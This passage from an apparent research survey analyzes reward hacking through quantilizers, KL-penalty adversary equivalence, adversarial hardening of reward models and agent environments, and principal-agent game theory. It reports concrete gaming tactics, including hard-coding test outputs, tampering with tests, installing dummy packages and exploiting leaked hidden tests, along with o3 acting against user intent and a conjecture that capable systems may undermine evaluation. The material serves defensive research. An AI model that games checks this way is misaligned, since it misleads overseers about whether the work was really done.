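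The opponent's weights also help find faults in the proxy. For the Max-Min policy in traffic, nearly all the weight in the worst linear reward fell on headway, the gap between vehicles. A designer might therefore check how the proxy scores headway before training again.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) gives a worst-case guarantee without any estimate of correlation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the idea with a system tasked with winning money on the stock market. A system that simply maximizes its winnings does not account for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

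A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer limited to trades the humans might have made.

Choosing from the top fraction q makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

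expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q.

If ordinary trading has an expected cost of 0.001 and q = 0.01, the expected cost of quantilized trading is at most 0.1. This cap holds even if an opponent chooses the cost of each action after seeing the ranking, so the designer doesn't need to know those costs. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected proxy score. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in ordinary trading, the opponent could put all the cost on that action and exceed the cap.

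The cap can still allow too much risk. If one base action in a thousand is a disaster, and all the disasters score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one a tenth of the time. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step separately. Over three steps, some sequences of actions could become a million times more likely than under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over plans.

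Whether a policy counts as safe depends on which opponent the designer assumes. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has χ² = 99. With a correlation of r = 0.6, it would need a proxy gain of about 8 standard deviations before Liu and colleagues' formula guaranteed any improvement. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average only about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The quantilizer's guarantee about costs still holds, but the correlation alone doesn't guarantee that it beats the traders.

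### The opponent inside a penalty

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends earlier work showing that, for a large family of penalties, penalizing a policy for straying from a reference policy is mathematically the same as planning against an adversary. Such penalties, like quantilizers, are standard examples of mild optimization. Many people recommend mild optimization because they think of gaming as benign error, and they often present it as an alternative to planning against an adversary.

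The most familiar case is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which developers of chat models use to keep a model close to its starting point. For a single decision with reference policy π₀, training maximizes

E_π[r(a)] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Here r(a) is the proxy reward for action a, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Now remove the penalty and add an opponent who subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action. A negative Δ(a) raises the reward. The opponent has a limited budget:

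Σ π₀(a) · exp(β·Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

Every cut uses up some of the budget, and the opponent can pay for cuts only by raising rewards elsewhere. Cuts are cheap for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. To find how much the opponent can take from a policy π, write

β·E_π[Δ] − KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log( π₀(a)·exp(β·Δ(a)) / π(a) ) ≤ log Σ π₀(a)·exp(β·Δ(a)) ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the second follows from the opponent's budget. So the opponent can take at most KL(π‖π₀)/β, and it reaches that maximum by setting Δ(a) = (1/β)·log(π(a)/π₀(a)). The policy's worst-case reward is therefore its ordinary reward minus the KL penalty.

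Suppose β = 1, the reference policy takes each of two actions half the time, and the new policy takes the first action 90% of the time. The opponent lowers the first action's reward by 0.59 and raises the second's by 1.61. The new policy's expected reward falls by 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37, which equals its KL divergence from the reference policy.

Brekelmans and colleagues prove the result for sequences of decisions and for a wider family of divergences. They also show that, at the optimum under a KL penalty, the opponent's changes give every action the same adjusted value, so the policy gains nothing by favoring one action over another. This is a well-known property of equilibrium in games where players choose at random.

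Liu and colleagues say that earlier equivalence results of this kind don't cover their uncertainty set, because the correlation links the rewards in different situations. But solving for their opponent's best choice also gives a formula without an opponent, consisting of a proxy gain and a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

For this kind of method, planning against an adversary and adding a gentle penalty are therefore largely equivalent. One engineer may add a KL penalty because the proxy is noisy, and another may plan against a hostile choice of reward. If their settings match, they solve the same problem and want the same policy. Whether that policy succeeds or fails would not show which of them was right about the system. The equivalence also does not make the trained system an adversary, since the opponent represents the designer's uncertainty about the reward. The equivalence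 covers only an opponent that changes rewards within a fixed budget, not a system that looks for ways around new defences or one with goals of its own.

Thinking about the opponent is still useful in practice, because the limit on how far it can lower rewards shows which errors the penalty covers. If the reference policy produces some output once in a million times, the opponent can lower the reward for it by at most log(1,000,000)/β, or about 13.8 when β = 1. If the reward model overrates that output by 100, the error is larger than the opponent could produce, and the worst-case guarantee no longer applies. Engineers who think of the penalty as mild optimization have the same problem, since a KL penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

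## Adversarial training of graders and environments

Adversarial training uses a real opponent, usually another language model, whereas the opponent in a KL penalty exists only in the mathematics. The attacker looks for outputs that the grader scores too highly, the designer repairs the grader so that those outputs score badly, and the attacker tries again. If the grader is a reward model, the designer repairs it by adding the attacker's outputs to its training data as examples of bad answers. If it is a test suite, someone has to rewrite the tests or block access to files.

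If gaming is adversarial, repairs in this loop should work against the exploits they were made for, but new exploits should then appear, and the grader should have to keep improving for as long as the policy does. The exploits should eventually run out if gaming is more like a limited stock of bugs.

### Finding overrated answers without the true reward

To tell whether a reward model has overrated an answer, the attacker needs an estimate of the answer's true quality, which nobody can look up. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model to make this estimate. In the paper's controlled experiments, the two models were trained on the same comparisons between answers, but in a different order. Such models tend to agree about familiar kinds of answer but may disagree about unfamiliar ones. If the first model gives an answer a high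 score and the second gives it a very low one, this suggests that the first is wrong.

The attacker is a language model with 8 billion parameters, which learns by reinforcement learning. For an answer y to a prompt x, it earns

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

Here R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the average score R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10 and T = 0, an answer that both models score at +1 gets a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while an answer that R₁ scores at +1 and R₂ scores at −2 gets 1 + 20 = 21.

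Disagreement was useful only when it was large. Bukharin and colleagues compared it with the scores of a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers. They therefore keep only attacks on which disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations higher than usual. They pair each attack with an ordinary answer that R₁ rated above average and label the attack as the worse of the two, so no hand labelling is needed. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack that model.

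The attacks exposed odd weaknesses in leading reward models. One with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and one with 340 billion gave high scores to text without punctuation.

To test the repairs, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on a hardened reward model, an ordinary one, two kinds of ensemble, and a reward model trained with random answers to other prompts as bad examples. Larger language models judged the results. Policies trained on the hardened model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on the ordinary one. In the controlled setting, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay gaming. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

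### A hacker and an auditor

If both reward models overrate the same answer, they don't disagree, so an attacker that searches for disagreement won't find the error. This is likely for biases that both models learned from shared training data, such as a preference for long answers or for agreeing with the user. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't rely on disagreement.

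They leave the reward model R unchanged and train two other networks against each other. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker is a language model rewarded with

R(x, y) + λ·log A,

minus a KL penalty. Since log A is near zero when the Auditor is convinced and strongly negative when it is suspicious, the Hacker learns to score highly without being caught. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest answers and on older ones that fooled it, which keeps it from forgetting earlier exploits.

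The Auditor also needs examples of exploits, and again no true reward is available. Beigi and colleagues start from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They treat a Hacker answer as suspect if it scores higher than the preferred answer but, in the reward model's activations, the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker answer differs from the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

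In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on R·A^γ instead of R. With γ = 2, an answer that scores 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.71 if the Auditor gives it an 89% probability of being genuine, and about 0.04 if that probability is 21%.

The researchers compared this with Bukharin and colleagues' method. In coding tasks where a model could hard-code the expected outputs or tamper with the tests, an 8-billion-parameter model gamed 56.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 36.4% with the older method and 18.4% with the Auditor. With the Auditor, the model also passed slightly more held-out tests than after ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, without an Auditor, gave 32.3%, so most of the improvement over the older method came from the Auditor rather than better attack data.

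Across three kinds of gaming, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine answers and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. Those rates would be a bigger problem where exploits are rare. If 1% of answers were exploits, the coding Auditor would flag about six genuine answers for every exploit it caught.

Beigi and colleagues freeze their Auditor once the policy starts training, even though they describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. They expect the Auditor to hold up because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and ordinary training pushes less hard. More hardening does not always help. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares two strengths of adversarial training for reward models and reports that both produced better policies than an unhardened model, with no significant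 difference between the two.

### Stress tests

A designer can also look for flaws without training an attacker, by editing answers and checking how the score changes. Rephrasing an answer should not change its score, and breaking its reasoning should lower it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Rephrasing or padding a solution nearly always moved the score by less than 0.1, so a test limited to such edits would have passed both a Skywork model and a Qwen model. But when the researchers attached a solution to an unrelated question, the Skywork model typically cut its score by about 0.8, while the Qwen model mostly left it unchanged.

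The same approach works on graders written as code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing these graders (feeding them many varied inputs to expose bugs) before training. A typical bug is accepting printed output as proof that a program works.

### Repairing environments

Coding agents usually train in an environment, which combines a task, a workspace and a script that checks the result. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) describes a way to repair these scripts with three agents. A hacker tries to pass the check without doing the task, a fixer patches the check, and a solver does the task honestly to confirm that the patch hasn't blocked legitimate work. When the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution in one experiment to save money, the fixer blocked a legitimate programming function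 that the reference solution didn't use.

One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected ones. Patching any one of these exploits left the others open.

On KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast GPU code, the loop cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it cut the rate only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench tasks share one checking script, so a fix for one task protects the rest, whereas Terminal Bench tasks have less in common.

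Several of the same researchers later improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They first audited 1,860 tasks and found exploits in 22% of them. They then moved the checking script into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files, and ran the repair loop with a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the stronger Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

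| Version of the tasks | Honest work | Attack with known exploits as hints | Attack without hints | Attack with the checking code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4 | 18.3 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| Sandbox and one round of repair | 93.8 | 15.4 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| Sandbox and repeated repair | 91.2 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Attacks given hints about known exploits were more successful than attacks without hints on the original tasks, but less successful after the repairs. This fits the prediction that repairs work best against familiar exploits. Repeated repair also worked better than a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, partly because some exploits were found only after the fixer had closed others.

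Automated searches for exploits make mistakes too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attacker that was asked to produce wrong patches that still pass the tests. When it had not seen the correct patch, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct patch. Real flaws in the tests were still common. In one published training set, 19.4% of 873 solutions passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the task described.

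### Does the loop converge?

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attacker no longer succeeded. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) likewise describes running a "hack agent" on a language model's training environments until the agent could not exploit any of them. These results show only that one kind of attacker could no longer find exploits. The MiMo developers still kept auditing throughout training.

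Another developer's experience suggests that this was wise. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developer audited the environments before training and then merged 305 fixes across 114 of its environment repositories during the run. Some environments leaked answers, for example through the names of hidden tests or a project's version history. Others were broken, with empty task descriptions or missing files, so the 305 fixes are not a count of exploits.

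Experiments with Go give a cleaner test of convergence, though they are now dated. An opponent trained to beat KataGo won by luring it into losing a large ring of stones, a trick that human players can easily learn to avoid. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove this weakness through further training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.

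With a moderate amount of search, each defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games against the final defender, even when the defender searched very deeply. A new attacker that had never met the earlier defenders won 81% of games when the defender searched less but still played at a superhuman level. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. The defender's adversarial training had some value, because the new attacker won only 4% of games once the defender searched eight times as much.

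Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. More recent work outside Go has used much larger attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker and a defender that train against each other, and whose predecessors helped to train every production model since GPT-5.2. It tests whether hostile text can hijack a model, which is a different problem from gaming a score, but its developers also say that robustness "remains far from solved".

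### How robust a grader needs to be

A grader may need much less than full robustness. Unlike a Go program, which has to withstand any opponent someone might train, a grader only has to withstand the policy in training. That policy starts as an ordinary language model, and a KL penalty often keeps it close to that starting point.

Some of the most alarming attacks look irrelevant to ordinary training. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker without a KL penalty and passed its words through a scrambled vocabulary before they reached the grader. A top-ranked reward model scored all 800 resulting gibberish strings above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish scored very badly, so a policy would have to search for gibberish that scores well, and an ordinary policy starts far from producing it.

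Bukharin and colleagues compared a dedicated attacker with an ordinary policy trained on the plain score for three times as long as was best for quality. In the controlled setting, about 8% of the ordinary policy's answers were overrated, against 99% of the attacker's. Human judges reviewing attacks on three leading reward models put the ordinary policy's rate at 18% to 24%. Even so, a grader that delays gaming by a factor of two or three may be good enough if the developer plans to stop training before gaming begins.

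How much weaker the policy is than a dedicated attacker depends partly on what it can find out about the checks. Claude Opus 5 beat the repaired tasks in 12% of attempts when it could not see the checking code and in 63% when it could. Zhong and colleagues consider the setting without access the realistic one, since agents in training do not normally see the code. But those agents get a score after every attempt, and over thousands of attempts they can learn a good deal about what passes.

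An ordinary policy may also find flaws that a dedicated attacker misses. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The search failed completely against the Qwen grader, and the longest strings lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.44. But a small policy trained on that grader learned to write very short answers that avoided errors by containing almost nothing. In their experiments, policies reached scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. These were hard competition problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could rarely solve honestly, so training favoured gaming unusually strongly. Still, the result means that a grader's resistance to one attacker is weak evidence of how well it will resist a policy that searches differently.

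The most relevant attacker therefore resembles the current policy, and it goes out of date as the policy improves. *Avalon-M1* dealt with this by searching the policy's own attempts for exploits throughout the run.

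## The designer and the system as players with different goals

Unlike the attackers in adversarial training, which earn reward for fooling a grader, an ordinary policy earns reward only for a high score, and any loss to the designer is a side effect. Game theory can describe this situation without assuming hostility. The system's goal is the score, the designer's goal is the true reward, and the analysis predicts how each would respond to the other. Economists have long used such models to study employers and workers, whom they call principals and agents.

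### Paying for what is easy to measure

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The teachers in this example spend more of their limited time on what raises their pay, without wishing the students any harm. The same incentive can also lead to cheating, as when a South Carolina teacher gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

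In the model, an agent divides attention between several activities. Suppose a builder can spend time on careful work, which the client can't measure, or on finishing punctually, which the client can. The client pays

α × (measured punctuality) + β,

where β is a fixed wage and α sets the size of the bonus. The builder will happily work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. If α = 0, the client can ask for the best division and the builder will go along with it. If α is even slightly above zero, an hour spent on punctuality earns something extra and an hour spent on care does not, so care falls to zero. If a careless job is worthless to the client, the best contract therefore has no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common.

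The result is this extreme because the builder will do some work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between the two activities. More generally, the best bonus is smaller when the activities compete for attention and larger when doing one makes the other easier. The principal can also restrict competing activities, or give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest.

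Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this reasoning to AI. Most contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or afford to write them all down. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so they call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Unlike a human worker, who arrives with their own preferences, an AI system gets its goal from the designer. The two can still conflict, because when the stated reward differs from what the designer values, actions that raise one can lower the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call systems in this position "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their rewards or manipulate people.

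Their advice for a self-driving car is similar to the advice about the builder. Developers can easily reward a quick journey but find it hard to score consideration for other drivers, so it may be best for them to reward speed less than they could.

Human contracts also have a safeguard that reward functions lack, because law, custom and conscience supply implied terms. Someone paid only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Modern language models have learned a great deal about implied terms, but that isn't enough to make them comply. OpenAI's o3 carried out a plan that it could later describe to METR's testers as contrary to the user's intention. Whether a system complies depends on how much weight the designer's intention has in its behaviour compared with the score.

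### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make this weight explicit. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a task has several dimensions, N in all.
2. The evaluation captures only K of them, with K less than N.
3. The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort.
5. When a system has several tools, pairs of tools create further dimensions of quality.

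The first four are enough for the main result. Let wᵢ be the designer's weight on quality i and rᵢ the weight the evaluation gives it. The alignment gap λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's own objective. The system then behaves as if its weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

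The argument requires only that the system's behaviour fits these weights, not that the system represents them internally. Effort on each quality has diminishing returns. Relative to the other qualities, the system gives the unmeasured ones less weight than the designer does, so it puts less effort into them than the designer would choose, and the total value to the designer is lower than it could be.

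In a simple example, the designer values two qualities equally, each with weight 1, and the evaluation measures only the first, also with weight 1. Effort e spent on a quality produces √e of it, and the total effort available is 1. With a gap of 0.5, the system's weights are 1 and 0.5. Because returns follow a square root, the system does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights, with 0.8 going to the first quality and 0.2 to the second. The table shows the results for other gaps, although the theorem excludes gaps of 0 and 1.

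| Alignment gap λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

The designer loses about 5% of the best possible value when the gap is 0.5 and 29% when it is 1. In this game, the loss therefore depends on the size of the gap and may be small. The loss can be total if the designer needs both qualities at once. For example, if the value were the product of the two qualities instead of their sum, a system that put all its effort into the first would produce no value.

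### How much the axioms assume

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They chose axioms that they thought no alignment researcher would deny, but the proof requires more assumptions than those axioms appear to contain.

One extra assumption concerns what the score leaves out. In reply to the objection that a single grader could judge the overall quality of the work, Wang and Huang argue that a single number is a single dimension, so K = 1 and nearly everything goes unmeasured. But in the example above, if a grader's only output were the sum of the two qualities, the system would split its effort evenly, whatever the gap, because that sum is exactly what the designer values. The loss arises when a score ignores some qualities or weights them wrongly. Real graders surely do both to some extent, but how much depends on the particular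 grader and can't be determined by counting its outputs.

The gap must also be above zero. The argument is that training would be pointless if evaluation had no effect on behaviour. That is true, but a trained system need not trade the designer's objective against its score, because it might learn from incomplete scores to do the whole job. The axioms put no lower limit on λ, and with a gap of 0.1 the loss in the example is about a tenth of one percent.

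The claim about tools has a more serious problem. Each tool adds at least one quality (whether the system uses it correctly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another (whether the output of one suits the other). If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluators who can run three checks per tool would cover 55% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 6% with 100. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang infer from this that reward hacking grows "without bound".

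The loss need not grow as coverage falls, even in their own model. If all the qualities have equal value, with the same square-root returns and a gap of 0.5, going from 10 tools to 100 cuts the loss from 4.8% of the best possible value to 2.4%. When almost everything is unmeasured, almost every quality has its weight reduced by the same factor, so the system divides its effort nearly as the designer would. With a gap of 0.9, the loss rises at first, from 20% to 41%, but falls to 17% at 1,000 tools. The proof assumes that distortion always increases with the unmeasured share, which the earlier theorem does not establish. With no evaluation at all, the formula gives no distortion, just as the builder on a fixed wage divides the hours as the client asks.

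This doesn't make it safe to give agents many tools and few checks. The model assumes that a system always uses its whole budget of effort and already shares part of the designer's objective, and a system with no evaluation might do neither. But the number of unmeasured qualities is a poor predictor of how much damage gaming will do.

### The designer moves first

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it and responds. Training fits this pattern if the designer commits to a reward and the policy adapts to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes reward hacking as the follower responding correctly to a badly chosen reward, much as a contractor takes advantage of a badly written contract.

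This differs from the zero-sum games behind maximin, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and the leader gains nothing by moving first. In other games, committing first can help. Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which a player earns 2 if both choose at the same time but 3.5 by committing first to a random mixture of moves, because the commitment changes the other player's best response. A designer who treats the policy as a pure adversary would overlook this. Many changes to the reward leave both sides better off, since a policy can score well by doing what the designer wants.

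The designer may do best by committing to a reward that differs from the user's true values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, consider a language model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on those values raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%, for an average value of 1.69. They prove that when rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the designer does best by giving the maximum to every answer above a certain quality and 0 to those below it. The cap matters because exaggerated rewards also exaggerate any mistakes in the reward model, and a lower cap keeps the policy closer to its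 starting point.

Which player leads depends on how training works. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, the reward model responds to the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) therefore models the policy as the leader, whose outputs influence the rewards it will receive later. The designer then loses the advantage of moving first.

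### Scores that make honest work pay

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study a leader who has to judge people who know the rules. In their example, a school finds that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues think a zero-sum model, which early work on adversarial learning used for problems such as spam, fits this setting poorly because both sides gain when a good student gets into a good college.

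In this game, the school publishes its rule, and each family then decides whether to change what the school sees, at a known cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a family will spend anything less than 2 to get in. Suppose each book costs 0.02 and the school wants families who originally had at least 100. If it sets the cut-off at 199, a family with 100 books will buy another 99 for 1.98, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2, which isn't worth it. The school admits exactly the families it wanted, though those with fewer than 199 books have to buy more to get in.

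Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find nearly optimal rules when costs have roughly this form, in which the cost of a state doesn't depend on how a person reaches it. For general costs, the problem is computationally intractable. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and fairly inaccurate estimates of its cost. In training an AI system, a KL penalty plays a similar role to the price of books because it penalizes departures from the reference policy. It deters only exploits that are far from what the reference policy already does.

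The school's rule treats every response to it as manipulation. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that some responses are what the evaluator wants. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a student's test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

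This works only if the shortcuts aren't too efficient. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and get the same marks with 12 minutes to spare. No grading rule that rewards higher marks could then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever this kind of substitution is impossible, some weighted sum of the marks will make the student do the desired work.

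The student cares only about marks, and the teacher never measures learning directly, but the student still spends every hour studying. This cannot happen under Wang and Huang's theorem, which assumes that each unit of effort improves only one quality. Wang and Huang accept that qualities can be correlated but still expect some underinvestment. In the classroom example, the student does not underinvest in learning, because studying raises both marks and each shortcut raises only one.

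The lookup-table compiler from *SpecBench* shows how much the weights can matter. It beat the genuine compiler because only the visible tests counted. If the hidden tests had counted equally, the two would have almost tied at about 48% each, and with somewhat more weight on the hidden tests, the genuine compiler would have won.

### When the designer doesn't know the system's options

A teacher can choose good weights only if she knows what shortcuts exist and how much they raise the score. The designers of the boat-racing agent did not know about the lagoon. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst result across any other actions the agent might have.

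Suppose the agent receives a third of the output, and the principal knows of an action that would earn the agent 400 on average after costs. The agent may have other options, but will choose one only if it earns at least 400 on average. The principal keeps twice as much of the output as the agent, so she can count on an average of at least 800. Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the output. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, later showed that a principal can usually improve the guarantee by choosing at random among several linear contracts.

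This is worst-case planning against a self-interested agent. In robust optimization over rewards, the imagined opponent chooses what the designer values. Here the principal is uncertain about what the agent can do, but the agent still chooses whatever benefits it most. Her guarantee depends on being able to ignore actions that would hurt them both, so she would lose it against an agent willing to accept a loss in order to harm her.

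The result also requires the principal to observe the output she cares about. An AI designer usually observes only a proxy, and a share of the proxy guarantees nothing about the true reward. Carroll adds that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a great deal from a harmful action, such as stealing all the output. A system that can overwrite its own score has a similar opportunity.

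### Predictions

If gaming systems are self-interested in this sense, changing their rewards should change their behaviour. In the example with two qualities and a gap of 0.5, halving the weight on the measured quality moves the split from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.69 and 0.31, and raises the value from 1.342 to 1.387. Designers can also broaden the score. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest adding rewards for advertising revenue, the size of the network and the absence of bad publicity. They compare this to selling a firm to its manager, who then cares about everything that affects its profits. However, the broader measures are also proxies, and a capable system might find ways to raise them too.

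The model predicts that patching one measure will move the distortion elsewhere. If the example has a third quality of equal value, again with only the first measured and a gap of 0.5, effort splits into 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. If the designer also starts measuring the second quality, the split becomes 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The third quality now gets less effort than before the patch, but the total value still rises from 1.63 to 1.67, so new neglect after a patch does not mean that the patch failed.

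The model also predicts where gaming is likely to appear. Wang and Huang divide the system's weight on each quality by the designer's to get a distortion index. If human raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, a reward model trained on their judgments will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index predicts flattery. Designers can estimate the reward model's weights before deployment by computing its gradients or scoring slightly altered answers. Wang and Huang propose testing the theory by giving the same system different numbers of tools and checking the qualities that its evaluation leaves out, but they report no such experiment.

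All of these predictions assume that the system works within a fixed evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial argument, that above some level of capability a system would benefit from making its outputs harder to evaluate, because further honest work would bring diminishing returns. More capability could then leave the designer worse off for a while, and better measurement might not help. If they are right, a system could start undermining its evaluation without any change in its goals.

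## The case that gaming is ordinary statistical error

A gap between score and true value appears whenever someone compares imperfect estimates and picks the highest, because the highest estimate is usually highest partly by luck. This happens even without an opponent or a self-interested player. If this selection effect explains most specification gaming, designers mainly need better estimates and more modest expectations.

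### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about people who rank options by estimated value. Suppose three projects are each worth 0, and an analyst estimates each one with a normal error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. With thirty such projects, the average shortfall is about 2.04. The shortfall shrinks when the projects differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding a mistake in their simulations.

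The same thing happens in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Answers (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
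| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The winner's true value is half its score because true value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. In general, the true value's share of the score is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. The shortfall grows with n, from 1.09 to 2.29, but the true value grows by the same amount, so more selection still produces better answers.

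Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The designer starts with a prior, which describes how true values vary among the options, and a model of how accurate the scores are, then uses Bayes' rule to move each score towards the prior's average. In this example the adjustment halves every score, so the designer expects 1.77 from the best of 100 answers and gets 1.77 on average.

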